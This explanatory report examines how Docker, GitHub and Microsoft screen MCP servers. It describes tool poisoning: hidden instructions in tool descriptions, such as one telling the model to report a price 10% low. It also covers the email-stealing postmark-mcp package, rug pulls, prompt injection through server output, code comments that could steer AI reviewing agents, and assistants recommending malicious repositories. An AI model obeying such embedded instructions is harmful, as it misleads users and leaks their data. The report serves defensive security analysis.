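# How Docker, GitHub and Microsoft vet MCP servers, and whether curation can replace legal liability

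## What MCP servers are and why catalogs are asked to screen them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications find and call outside tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. One server might search a company's files, and another might send email or query a database. The host application, such as a code editor or chat assistant, connects to servers on the user's behalf. By July 2026, the main software kits for building hosts and servers had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes.

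Anyone can write a server, and most come from third parties the user doesn't know. Users find them in catalogs. Some catalogs are open directories with little or no screening. Others are screened by their owners, including Docker's signed and reviewed catalog, GitHub's partner directory and the registry Microsoft announced for Windows. The problems that screening needs to catch depend on how a host and a server work together.

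### From a request to a tool call

The user first adds the server to the host's configuration file. The entry is a command that starts the program if the server is local, meaning it runs on the user's machine, or a web address if it is remote and runs on its operator's machine. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives the examples of a local server that lets the Claude Desktop application access files and a remote one that the error-monitoring company Sentry runs on its own platform.

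The host then fetches the list of tools, each with a name, a set of parameters and a description in ordinary language. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes the steps that follow. When the user types a request, the host sends the language model its standing instructions, the tool list and the conversation so far. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to fill in. The host calls that tool on the server and returns the result to the model, which writes the answer. The July 2026 version of the standard dropped the opening handshake between host and server, so each call is now a self-contained message. The model still chooses a tool by reading its description.

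The server's author writes that description and can use it for tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions for the AI model in a tool's description or output. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a server that looked up the price of a cryptocurrency. After a harmless opening, its description included an instruction to report the price 10% too low. Users often see only a shortened description, while the model receives the whole text. Tool poisoning succeeded in 64% of attempts on average across five models, ranging from 10% with Llama 3.1 70B to 97% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Beyond the Protocol* attributes Llama's low rate mainly to poor tool use, not to any recognition of the attack. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these rates don't describe current models.

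As a safeguard, hosts ask the user by default to confirm each tool call, but Li and Gao found that they also offer an automatic mode that skips this step. Nine of the 20 people Song and colleagues interviewed also said they stopped reading such prompts closely after the first few.

### What a local server can reach

Installing a local server often takes one command. Typing "npx" and a package name downloads the package from npm, the main public repository for JavaScript code, and runs it. The program then has the user's full permissions, as *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out. Without isolation, it can read private keys, delete files or send data to any address on the internet, even before the AI model calls a tool. In June 2026 a package appeared on npm that imitated the official server for Postgres databases. It sent the machine's name and working directory to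 an outside address as soon as anyone installed it, according to *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws and malware.

The standard's guidance deals with this mostly through user consent. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a host with one-click installation to show the exact command, identify it as dangerous and wait for approval. It only recommends running the server in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. A host can therefore follow every mandatory installation rule and still give a stranger's program unrestricted access to the machine.

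### The postmark-mcp package

The best-known malicious MCP server appeared in September 2025. An employee of Postmark, an email delivery service, had written an MCP server for it, and the code was on GitHub, but Postmark later said it had not published the package on npm. On 15 September, an npm user called phanpak, whose account held 31 other packages, published a copy there under the same name, postmark-mcp, with the Postmark employee listed as its author.

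The early versions worked as the genuine server did. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that blind-copied every email the server sent to an outside address. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, counted fifteen clean versions before it. The timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* puts the first release and the harmful one within two days of each other. Those dates do not fit Koi's account of a tool that developers had come to rely on, in a pattern where software can be legitimate "for months". Any trust the package had came from a borrowed name and working code. It would still have passed a catalog check that required only a series of clean releases.

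The confirmation prompt would not have helped either. In the code Snyk published, the model supplies the recipient, subject and text, and the server adds the blind copy after the call arrives. A user who inspected every call would have seen nothing odd, and the server's reply listed only the intended recipient. The tool's description also contained no malicious instructions, so a scan for tool poisoning would have found nothing.

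The number of people whose emails were stolen is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were taken a day, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Koi called this a guess, and it sells a product that blocks such packages. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, but that total includes the clean versions, and one user can account for several downloads. ReversingLabs, another security company, noted that the genuine project on GitHub had two stars and one watcher, and the company's product director thought the attack might have been a test. The number of affected organisations could be well below 300.

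When Koi asked for an explanation, phanpak deleted the package without replying. It was gone from npm by 25 September, about eight days after the harmful version appeared. Existing installations kept working, and kept blind-copying emails, until someone uninstalled them.

### Open directories and the "safe to use" label

npm is a general repository that takes packages of every sort. A directory devoted to MCP servers might be expected to look harder, and in mid-2025 Song and colleagues tested three of the largest: Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, which then listed over 7,000, 13,000 and 5,000 servers. They wrote a server with a single weather tool. When called, the tool ran a function named "get_weather_forcast", one letter short of a harmless function that sat near the top of the file, and blank lines pushed the misspelled one far down. That function stood in for an attack and did no damage.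 The project's documentation openly described the server as a simulation of malicious behaviour and explained how it worked.

All three directories accepted the server without a warning. Submission required little more than a name and a GitHub address. At the time, MCP.so showed no security labels, Smithery marked some servers as "scanned", and Glama labelled the submitted server "safe to use".

A scanner looking for harmful operations would have found none, so the test is limited evidence about code scanners. It is stronger evidence that nobody read the documentation, or that nobody acted on it. The label is the more serious failure, because at least 14 of the 20 participants in the same project's user study said that signs such as star ratings and verified icons could make them more trusting and less watchful. When participants picked servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock directory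 in which four of 13 were malicious, 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious server. After the researchers told them that four were malicious, one participant found all four and eight found none.

Li and Gao studied a much larger sample, 67,057 servers in six catalogs, and found weak checks on who owned the code behind a listing. If a listing pointed to a GitHub address that its owner had given up or renamed, an attacker could sometimes claim the old name and take over the listing. In the four directories that only link to code stored elsewhere, their scanner found 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions, which suggests that ordinary bad code was far more common than visible tool poisoning.

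In October 2026, The Hacker News published *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a newer survey by the research lead at OX Security, which sells security products. It covers 15,465 server listings from five catalogs, with 5,095 distinct hostnames among them. Of these hostnames, 2.3% no longer led to a server, and six used expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive the requests of every agent still set up to call the old server. Another 0.45% ran through consumer tunnelling services, probably from somebody's home. A further 15.6% resolved to machines outside the United States, which isn't a defect in itself but matters to companies with rules on where their data may go.

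OX's published figures describe where servers run, not what they do or what a catalog checked before listing them, so they do not establish its conclusion that the marketplaces had "no guardrails and no review". There is also some doubt about the sample, because Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, names three catalogs as the source of the same 15,465 servers: the official MCP Registry, GitHub's and that of the coding assistant Cline. The solid finding is the expired domains, which show that an entry can become unsafe after listing with no action by its original publisher.

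### Why published code cannot settle what a remote server runs

With a local server, a reviewer can obtain the program that will run on the user's machine, but it is hard to keep the reviewed and installed versions the same because commands like npx can fetch a fresh copy at each start. The reviewer never has the program that a remote server runs. Its operator may publish a clean repository and run something else behind the web address, as OX's article also warns, and nothing in the listing would reveal the difference.

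*Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the open internet, argues that its assessment could observe matters such as access control and the consistency of a tool's behaviour only by probing running servers, not by reading their code or catalog entries. But a probe records only how the server behaved at the time. The operator can change the program an hour later, or have it respond differently to a suspected tester than to a customer. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), the protocol has no way to tie a tool description to a version, so a server that passed an audit may later behave entirely differently, which security researchers call a rug pull. Vetting remote servers therefore depends heavily on who the operator is and how closely someone monitors the server.

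### What the official MCP Registry checks

The official MCP Registry, an open-source index run by the MCP community, opened in September 2025, a week before postmark-mcp appeared on npm. Each entry gives a server's name, a description and a pointer to a package or web address, but the registry doesn't store the server's code. Other catalogs can use these entries in their own lists.

The registry's main check is on names. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that every server name begins with a GitHub account or a web domain, which the publisher must prove it controls. The registry also checks that the publisher controls the package behind the entry. For a container image (a packaged program with everything it needs to run), a label inside the image must match the server's name, according to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry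 package* records a 2026 flaw in this narrow check. When the site storing the image refused the registry's request because the registry had sent too many, the registry accepted the entry without looking at the label.

Under these rules, phanpak could not have registered a name under Postmark's domain. But the name check would have allowed an entry for postmark-mcp under phanpak's own GitHub account, pointing to a package that phanpak did control.

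The registry leaves the scanning of code to package repositories such as npm and to downstream catalogs. Before the launch, one of its maintainers told the security company Socket that source-code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning would wait for later versions. The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and completely broken servers, but Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive". They remove a server by marking its entry "deleted", and each downstream catalog decides whether to drop the server too. npm hosted the harmful version of postmark-mcp, so relying on package repositories leaves much of the screening to the downstream catalogs. The registry's documentation directs host applications to those catalogs rather than to the registry itself.

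### Five kinds of check

A catalog can do this work in five ways, and postmark-mcp shows the reach of each.

An identity check establishes who published a server. Here, it would have needed to establish whether the phanpak account belonged to Postmark; proof that phanpak controlled the account would have been useless. Provenance is evidence of who built a program and from which source code. The package offered no such evidence; ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* notes that it declared no source repository. Comparing the package with the genuine project on GitHub would have exposed the extra line.

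Inspection means reading the code, scanning it or running it under observation to see what it does. It could have caught the blind copy if someone had inspected version 1.0.16 instead of relying on the results for an earlier release.

Containment limits what a running server can reach, such as files, passwords and network addresses. It would have protected the rest of the user's machine but not the emails, because the server had to contact Postmark to work, and Postmark's service delivered the stolen copies.

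Withdrawal means removing a server after something goes wrong. Deleting the catalog entry prevents new installations. To protect existing users, the catalog must also warn them or disable their installed copies. For a remote server, it must get users' host applications to stop calling the server's address.

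## Docker's signed and reviewed catalog

Docker makes software for building container images and running them partly isolated from the rest of the machine. On 22 April, Docker (2025) announced its catalog of more than 100 MCP servers, including ones from the payments company Stripe and the search company Elastic. It described the tools as "verified" but did not explain what it had checked.

On 1 July, Docker (2025) invited any developer to submit a server and presented containers as the safer alternative to npx and similar commands. By then, users had downloaded images from the catalog more than a million times. In December 2026, the catalog had over 300 servers, according to Docker's documentation, which still labelled it a beta product. The large open directories list far more servers, so Docker's staff have fewer to look after.

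### How a server gets in

A developer submits a server by proposing a change, called a pull request, to the Docker MCP Registry. Docker draws the catalog's entries from this public GitHub repository. In its contributing guide, Docker asks for the address of a local server's source code, which must include a build recipe. Docker's submission tool can then build the image, start it and confirm that the server lists its tools. If a server can't start without a password or other settings, its developer may supply a written list of its tools, which the submission tool reads instead of running the server. Docker also asks for test credentials so its staff can try such a server themselves. Automated tests must pass and someone at Docker must approve the request before the server appears in the catalog, usually within a day.

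Docker's introduction to the registry says servers must have documentation, handle errors properly and "follow security best practices", a phrase it does not define. Docker may remove servers that fall short. The introduction does not mention any way to disable copies that people have already installed.

Local servers come in two tiers. Docker builds the image for a server marked "Built by Docker" from the source code on its own systems and signs it. It attaches a list of every component and a record of the build, and keeps scanning the image for known flaws. The database company ClickHouse chose this tier for its server. For a community-built server, the developer builds the image and Docker lists it. The server still runs in a container, but a reviewer who reads the published source code can't be sure that the image was built from it. The contributing guide's example of such a submission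 names an image without fixing its version. Unless Docker fixes the version elsewhere, the developer could later release a different program under the same name.

It is unclear how many community-built servers remain. Docker's current documentation says it "builds and signs all local servers in the catalog". In April 2026, the contributing guide still let developers submit their own images, with a warning that these would lack signatures. Docker may have closed the community-built tier since then, or the documentation may describe the usual practice as if it had no exceptions. Docker's overview page calls all 300-plus servers "verified", so that label doesn't show which ones Docker built.

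Remote servers belong to neither tier. A developer submits a web address, a link to documentation and the login method, so Docker has no image to build, sign or isolate. The entry's tool list is always empty, because the host gets the list from the running server. The operator can therefore change a tool's description after Docker approves the entry, without sending Docker a pull request.

### What a signature proves

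Docker signs an image with a private key that only it should hold. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the image came from Docker and that nobody has altered it since. Docker's signatures also appear in a transparency log, a public record that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) explains that a user's software can require proof that a signature is in the log before accepting an image, which makes a secret substitution detectable.

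These checks protect against someone who tampers with an image after Docker has built it, but they don't show whether the source code was safe. If the source contains a line that steals email, Docker's build system will include it in the image, and the signature will still be valid. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a review of where MCP defences sit, makes the same point about supply chains in general, that once a malicious component gets in, the later layers can run it correctly and still cause harm.

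### The December 2025 changes

Until late 2025, a catalog entry could point to a branch of a project's source code, and Docker would build whatever was there at the time. An attacker who took over the project could have changed the code without touching the entry. On 3 December, Docker (2025) described several changes, starting with commit pinning, which ties each entry to one exact revision of the source. The revision's identifier is calculated from its contents, so different code has a different identifier. A version tag is weaker because a project's owner can move it to other code. Docker's automated tests now reject a local server without a pin. Docker also copies the pin into the image's metadata, where users can compare it with the catalog entry.

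To keep pinned servers from going out of date, an automated job checks each project for newer revisions every night and opens a separate pull request for each server with an update. The old pin stays in place until Docker accepts the request. Bishop Fox, a security testing company, recommends a new review each time a pin changes.

Two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, review each proposed update and each new local server. They look for risky or malicious behaviour, write a report and attach a risk label. Docker published part of one report, which covered 23 revisions to Stripe's toolkit and rated the overall risk medium. Docker also planned regular reviews of whole projects, which could catch problems that earlier reviews of small changes had missed.

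The reviewing agents are open to attack, since a comment in the code could tell an agent to approve it. Docker runs the agents in isolated containers with a read-only copy of the code, no direct internet access and no passwords or keys. Only the report and the labels leave the container. A hijacked agent therefore can't steal Docker's credentials or alter the code. The isolation doesn't stop it from writing a favourable report on a malicious program, however, and Docker left the final decision to people.

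A critical finding fails the check and blocks the update. High and medium findings produce only a warning, and anything lower passes. In December 2025, Docker's staff were still reading the reports themselves, but the company said it eventually wanted to "auto-approve and merge most updated PRs". It did not say which warnings staff would still review.

Docker does not appear to have announced that automatic approval has begun. In April 2026 its contributing guide still required Docker's team to review every pull request. But the workload gives Docker a reason to automate approval. SourcePulse's *mcp-registry by docker*, a page of statistics on the repository, showed 810 pull requests in 30 days in May 2026, or 27 a day. The nightly job probably opened many of them.

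Docker also added an icon that marks each publisher as either "known" or part of the community. The icon describes the publisher, while the tier describes who built the image, so a community publisher's server can still have an image that Docker built. Docker reviews both groups. Like the trust signs in Song and colleagues' study, the icon may make users less watchful.

### postmark-mcp in Docker's process

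Docker's protection against a package like postmark-mcp would have depended on how the server was added to the catalog. If Docker had built its image from the genuine project on GitHub, the image would not have contained the extra line, even if no one had spotted it.

The impostor could instead have copied the project into its own GitHub repository and submitted that. A reviewer might have asked why a stranger was offering Postmark's server, but the contributing guide doesn't require proof that a submitter represents the company whose service the server uses. The icon would presumably have been labeled "community". Because the early versions were harmless, Docker would have built and signed a clean image.

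Commit pinning would then have kept users on the clean revision when the harmful one appeared. The nightly job would have proposed the new revision, and the AI agents would have reviewed a small change that sent a copy of every email to a fixed outside address. This review was the best chance of catching the attack, and Docker cites postmark-mcp as a reason for reviewing behaviour. But the update would have stopped automatically only if an agent had rated the finding critical. If the agent had rated it "high", whoever read the report would have decided. If that person had approved the update, Docker would have signed the malicious version too, and the container would not have stopped it from sending the copies.

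The impostor would have had an easier time getting a community-built image into the catalog, because it could have shown the reviewers clean source code and added the extra line only to the image. To find that line, Docker would have had to examine the image itself or watch what it sent.

None of the December measures existed when the real attack happened in September 2025. At that point Docker offered the two tiers and a review of submissions.

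### How reliable inspection is

Public evidence on inspection comes mostly from tools other than Docker's, and much of it is discouraging. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct servers and got more than 37,000 of them ready for testing while running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, which is too many for a warning to help in choosing servers for a catalog. Fewer than half of the warnings in a hand-checked sample were correct, and different scanners often gave inconsistent results.

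*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) suggests where such tools go wrong. One person checked 294 findings from the study's own scanner and judged 56% of them correct. The rate was 79% to 93% for flaws with a distinctive pattern in the text of the code, such as a dependency with no fixed version, but only 17% to 24% for flaws that depended on what the program later did with a value. The change in postmark-mcp is closer to the second kind, because blind copies are an ordinary feature of email software and the harm lay in whose address received them.

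Some scanners don't read the code. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) attributes false alarms from Cisco's scanner to an AI model that judged tools by their descriptions, so any powerful tool could look unsafe. VIPER-MCP's own scanner traces how data moves through the code, then tries to confirm each flaw on a running server. It raised no false alarms on the study's set of harmless servers, but it missed kinds of flaw it had no model for, including those that let attackers slip commands into database queries. It is also designed to find accidental weaknesses rather than malicious publishers.

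Scanners can also miss deliberate attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack. The open-source scanner mcp-scan caught four of them, all with poisoned tool descriptions.

Running several scanners helps only if someone can resolve their disagreements. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on a catalog of skills, which are add-ons for AI agents and are different from MCP servers. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one, and 468 by all three. Docker's use of two AI agents should be better than relying on one, though two coding agents may well miss more of the same problems than three scanners of different designs would.

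Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* is the closest published test of AI code review on MCP servers. An agent running Google's Gemini model examined 19,000 open-source MCP projects and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass with the same model removed findings that were obviously made up, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, which upheld 438, or 19%. That figure measures agreement between the two models, not the error rate of either. Docker's agents also have an easier task when they review a small update rather than a whole project, and current models are stronger.

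Docker's reviewers may therefore do much better than these tools. Outsiders can't tell, because Docker's December post didn't say how many of the reviewers' warnings were correct or how many planted attacks they caught. Both figures matter for automatic approval, since too many false alarms would lead staff to dismiss warnings, and a missed attack would be released with Docker's signature.

### Pinned servers with moving dependencies

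Most servers rely on dozens of packages by other people, and pinning the server doesn't necessarily pin those packages. In *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, Zorz (2026) reports tests by the network security company Corelight on a workstation in its lab. The configuration named one fixed release of a server and nobody changed it, yet the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library.

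The cause was uvx, a launcher for Python programs that works like npx does for JavaScript. It fetched the right release of the server but ignored the project's lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every dependency. Each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it took whatever versions the public Python repository offered at the time. A hijacked package may be online for only minutes or hours, so frequent rebuilding raises the chance of installing one. Corelight also examined 35 servers from two vendors' catalogs and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched packages from a public repository at every launch, or whenever someone installed the server or built its image.

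Prebuilt images avoid the first part of this problem. The packages are already inside the image, so a server starts with the same ones every time, unless it downloads more code or the user switches to a newer image. Corelight got a similar result without containers by installing five servers once from lock files and turning off update checks. It started them 457 times over two weeks, and their packages never changed.

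The risk remains while Docker builds the image. The commit pin sets which revision of the server's source Docker uses, but if the build recipe doesn't enforce a lock file, two builds of the same revision can contain different packages, and a review of the source changes wouldn't reveal the difference. A hijacked package that was online during the build would end up inside a properly signed image. Docker's component list would help staff find the affected images, but only after someone discovered that the package was bad.

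Packages fixed at one version also go out of date. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already behind the versions that uvx would have fetched that day. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) covers 52,895 image repositories on Docker Hub, the company's general hosting service. It found known flaws in 96.3% of them and at least one critical flaw in 93.4%. Most of these images aren't MCP servers, and a flawed package isn't always exploitable, but the figures suggest how widely known flaws build up in images that nobody rebuilds. Docker scans and updates the images it builds, but leaves that work to the developer for community-built images.

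### Flaws and incidents since December 2025

In its December 2025 post, Docker said its reviews had found problems in MCP servers and other projects but nothing malicious, "just logic errors with security implications". There still appears to be no public report of a malicious server in the catalog. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the reviews work, because nobody outside Docker knows how many attackers have tried to get one listed.

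Ordinary flaws have continued to appear in popular servers. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes weaknesses in two of them, MarkItDown and kubectl-mcp-server, that could expose data or passwords. It cites downloads from Docker Hub, but Docker Hub also hosts many images outside the MCP catalog, so those downloads don't show that Docker's reviewers had approved either server.

A more serious problem was in Docker's own MCP Gateway, which starts the containers and passes requests between host applications and servers. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026), published in June, disclosed that a malicious image could run code on the user's machine with full administrator rights. The gateway read a label inside the image and copied its contents, unchecked, into the command that started the container. Eventus Security's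 *Docker MCP Gateway Vulnerability Bypasses Container Isolation* appears to describe the same flaw and rates its severity at 8.7 out of 10. According to Eventus, the label could add an option that gave the container access to the machine's whole disk.

Until Docker fixed the flaw, a malicious image could switch off the isolation meant to contain it, though an attacker still had to get a user to run the image. The flaw mattered most for community-built servers, because isolation was the main protection Docker promised for them.

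Other attacks don't need a malicious server. MCPProxy's *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers* (2026) describes two that the security company Noma disclosed early that year. In DockerDash, hostile instructions hidden in metadata reached Docker's AI assistant, Ask Gordon, through legitimate components. ContextCrush affected Context7, a legitimate server from the software company Upstash that passed on text contributed by its users. Upstash deployed a fix within five days of Noma's report. MCPProxy warns that other servers that return public content, such as code search tools, remain vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Signing and pinning can't prevent these attacks, because the harmful text arrives after the server is running.

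## GitHub's partner directory and the Windows registry

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts the source code of most MCP servers. On 16 September 2025, a day after postmark-mcp appeared on npm, GitHub opened a catalog called the GitHub MCP Registry. Docker mostly distributes programs it has built itself, whereas GitHub's entries link to each project's source code and offer a button that installs the server in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Four months before the catalog opened, Microsoft had announced much stricter entry rules for a registry in Windows, but has put only some of them into practice.

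### How servers get into GitHub's catalog

GitHub began with a selection of servers from partner companies, such as the design company Figma, and from open-source projects. The catalog had 44 servers that autumn, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. To add a server, a developer first had to publish it in the official MCP Registry, which checks that the developer controls its name and package. The developer then emailed GitHub's partnerships team to ask for inclusion.

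GitHub does not appear to have published the team's criteria. Its launch announcements and its guide don't mention a code review, a scan or a test run. The team may do these checks privately, and 44 servers are few enough to check by hand. From the outside, though, the selection looks like an identity check, in which GitHub admits publishers it knows. That could keep out a stranger posing as Stripe, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw in Stripe's own server.

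GitHub sorts the servers in its catalog by community activity and by stars, which users give to projects they like. In its guide, GitHub calls thousands of stars and a verified organisation "a strong signal". Verification helps establish who the publisher is, but stars are poorer evidence, since the genuine Postmark project had only two.

Updates get even less visible scrutiny. GitHub shows developers how to automate releases so that marking a new version publishes the package to npm and updates its entry in the official MCP Registry. GitHub's catalog then picks up the change automatically. Docker reviews each update before releasing it, but GitHub describes no such step. If an attacker took over a listed publisher's account, a harmful release could reach GitHub's users by the same route as a genuine one.

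At launch, GitHub planned to automatically list any server that a developer published in the official registry. In the autumn guide, it expected this "in the next couple months". It does not appear to have announced since then that automatic listing has begun. The official registry leaves code scanning to others, so automatic listing would end partner selection without replacing it, unless GitHub added a check of its own.

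### Company allow lists

GitHub also lets a business restrict its staff to an allow list of servers. An administrator sets up an internal registry of approved servers and enters its address in GitHub's enterprise settings. When an employee tries to install a server in VS Code, GitHub checks the registry and blocks any server that isn't on it.

GitHub enforces the list but leaves the vetting to customers, suggesting in its guide that they run their own security checks before approving a server. Its sample list, for an imaginary bank, has three entries: GitHub's own server, Microsoft's MarkItDown and one of the bank's internal tools. Each entry has a name and a version number but no fingerprint of the code, so the bank would depend on whoever distributes the program to keep supplying the same code under that number.

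Enforcement started with VS Code, so a developer could at first still add an unlisted server to another host application. An allow list is still useful to a company with a security team, but it doesn't help a small firm without a security team decide which servers are safe.

### The OX Security marketplace test

The main public evidence for GitHub's selection comes from a 2026 test by OX Security, which submitted a harmless proof-of-concept server to 11 marketplaces. Nine accepted it, as Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic's MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* also reports. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* says that "only GitHub's managed registry blocked it". The company's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* recommends GitHub's registry as a verified source.

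These two OX Security articles report nine acceptances and one block across 11 marketplaces, but don't explain what happened at the remaining one. They also don't name the 11 marketplaces or mention Docker, and OX Security reserves the complete findings for a downloadable book. The articles therefore can't show whether GitHub's screening is better than Docker's.

It is also unclear what the block involved. The partnerships team could have turned down an unknown publisher, or never replied, without anyone reading the code. The server still stayed out, which is the result users need when a stranger submits something. But OX tested a new submission, and GitHub's published process is weakest for updates to servers already in the catalog.

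The result suggests that GitHub was still choosing servers itself at the time of the test. It also seems inconsistent with OX's broad criticism of marketplaces in its October 2026 survey, which by one account included GitHub's registry.

### The MarkItDown dispute

Security researchers may consider a server unsafe even if it comes from a well-known publisher. Microsoft's MarkItDown, which converts documents into text that AI models can read easily, was among GitHub's first 44 servers. On 8 December 2025, OX Security told Microsoft that the server could let an attacker read any local file. Microsoft replied that this was "working as designed", according to OX's *New MCP Security Flaws*.

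Microsoft argued that MarkItDown has only the permissions of the user who starts it. It added that the server by default accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, and that the documentation clearly states there is no login. The flaw never received a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability.

The two companies disagree about how far to trust other activity on that machine. OX Security warns that attackers can sometimes reach a local server through the user's browser, and advises developers not to open untrusted web pages while one is running. However, its summary of the flaws describes a web-page attack on kubectl-mcp-server but gives no method for MarkItDown.

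Microsoft is right that the MarkItDown server gains no extra permissions. But Microsoft's own list of threats to MCP, from May 2025, included inconsistent authentication and agents that run with all of a user's privileges. GitHub's identity check can't resolve a dispute like this, because nobody doubts that MarkItDown comes from Microsoft.

### Fake servers in ordinary GitHub repositories

GitHub's catalog covers a tiny part of what GitHub hosts. On 26 November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported two malicious MCP servers in ordinary repositories, posing as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. Once a user had copied the repository and added the server to a host application such as Claude or Cursor, starting the server triggered hidden code that began downloading malware before the AI model called any tool (The Hacker News, *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude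 and Cursor Users*, 2026).

One of the malicious programs watched the clipboard and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of 23 others. Those addresses had received about $49,900 since February, though that total doesn't measure victims' losses. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the servers belonged to a wider operation with 36 live repositories, 17 of which GitHub had removed by the date of Apiiro's report.

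Neither report places any of these servers in the GitHub MCP Registry. Users found the repositories through GitHub's ordinary search, where one of them came first in 18 of Apiiro's 54 test searches. The case shows how easily attackers can fake the measures GitHub uses to sort its catalog, though it is not a known failure of GitHub's curation. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like part of a batch created for the purpose. A bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 code changes, which made the projects look active. Fake stars wouldn't get a server past the partnerships team, but they could push it up the rankings if GitHub opened the catalog to everyone.

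A larger campaign earlier in the year did reach other catalogs. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by the browser security company Island, reports more than 800 malicious repositories disguised as MCP servers or skills. Island found more than 600 listings for them in public catalogs, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market, but it did not name GitHub's registry. It could not determine whether people had submitted the listings or the catalogs had collected them automatically.

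AI assistants also led users to the fakes. When Island asked Google's Gemini for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini's first recommendation was a malicious repository. ChatGPT suggested the same one as the best place to start. A curated catalog can't protect people whose assistants search the open web instead.

### Microsoft's five requirements for Windows

Microsoft's plan for Windows was to build checks into the operating system. On 19 May 2025, it promised a central registry limited to servers that met a security baseline. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) gives five requirements:

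1. Developers must sign their code, so that Windows can identify who issued it and block it later if necessary.
2. A server must not change its tool definitions while it is running.
3. The interfaces that a server exposes must undergo security testing.
4. Each server must have a package identity, the name and publisher that Windows attaches to an app installed in its package format.
5. Developers must declare the privileges their servers need.

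Microsoft did not say who would do the testing, and it warned that the requirements might change. It also planned to route all traffic between host applications and servers through a Windows proxy, which could enforce permissions and keep records. Users would have to approve each combination of host application and tool.

A public preview followed on 18 November, with the features off by default. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) called the new catalog the Windows on-device registry and referred to MCP servers as "agent connectors". Microsoft's current documentation still marks the registry as prerelease software.

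### What remains of the requirements

Microsoft kept its requirements for code signing and package identity, but left a gap for one format. In November, it said that every application must have a package and an identity backed by a trusted signature. Developers could use either MSIX, the standard Windows app package, or MCP bundles, a format made for MCP servers. In its current documentation, however, Microsoft classes bundles as "unpackaged" and says they can't run in isolation. Users can run them for testing by turning on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors".

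As with Docker's images, a signature doesn't show that a program is safe, but it may help after something goes wrong. Microsoft said that certificate checks and antivirus software could block malicious agents. If Windows also blocks malicious servers this way, as Microsoft planned in May, it could disable copies that people have already installed.

For isolated servers, Microsoft also kept the rule on fixed tool definitions, which requires the developer to include a fixed list of tools in the manifest, a file that describes the server to Windows. This makes it harder for a server to present harmless descriptions at installation and poisoned ones later. Microsoft's requirements don't prevent tool poisoning altogether, although the company had predicted they would. A developer could put hidden instructions in the original list, and a tool's output can still contain them.

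Microsoft seems to have dropped security testing, the only one of the five requirements that called for someone to examine how a server behaves. It did not mention testing among the November criteria, which cover packaging, identity, declared capabilities and isolation, and its documentation on registering and isolating servers describes no such test.

Developers must still declare the privileges their servers need, but the permission system makes these declarations less effective. An isolated server runs in a separate Windows session under its own account and can't read the user's files by default. If the server has declared that it needs a particular folder, Windows asks the user for permission. If the user agrees, every server that the host application uses gets the same access, according to Microsoft's documentation.

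Suppose a user connects a document organiser and a weather server to the same assistant. Once the user lets the organiser read the documents folder, the weather server can read it too, without separate approval. Isolated servers can also use the internet, so a malicious weather server could send those documents elsewhere.

### A registry on each computer

Microsoft does not appear to have built the central screening it promised. The on-device registry is a list on each computer that, according to Microsoft, lets agents find the servers available there. An app can add its own server during installation, and a developer can add one by running `odr.exe mcp add` with the location of a manifest or the web address of a remote server. Microsoft describes no review before the server appears in the list.

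Windows does filter the list. In November, Microsoft said the registry would return only servers that met its criteria for packaging, declared capabilities and isolation. Software can check all of these without anyone judging what the server is for. A package like postmark-mcp could have passed with a valid signature and an unchanged tool list, then used its internet access to copy emails.

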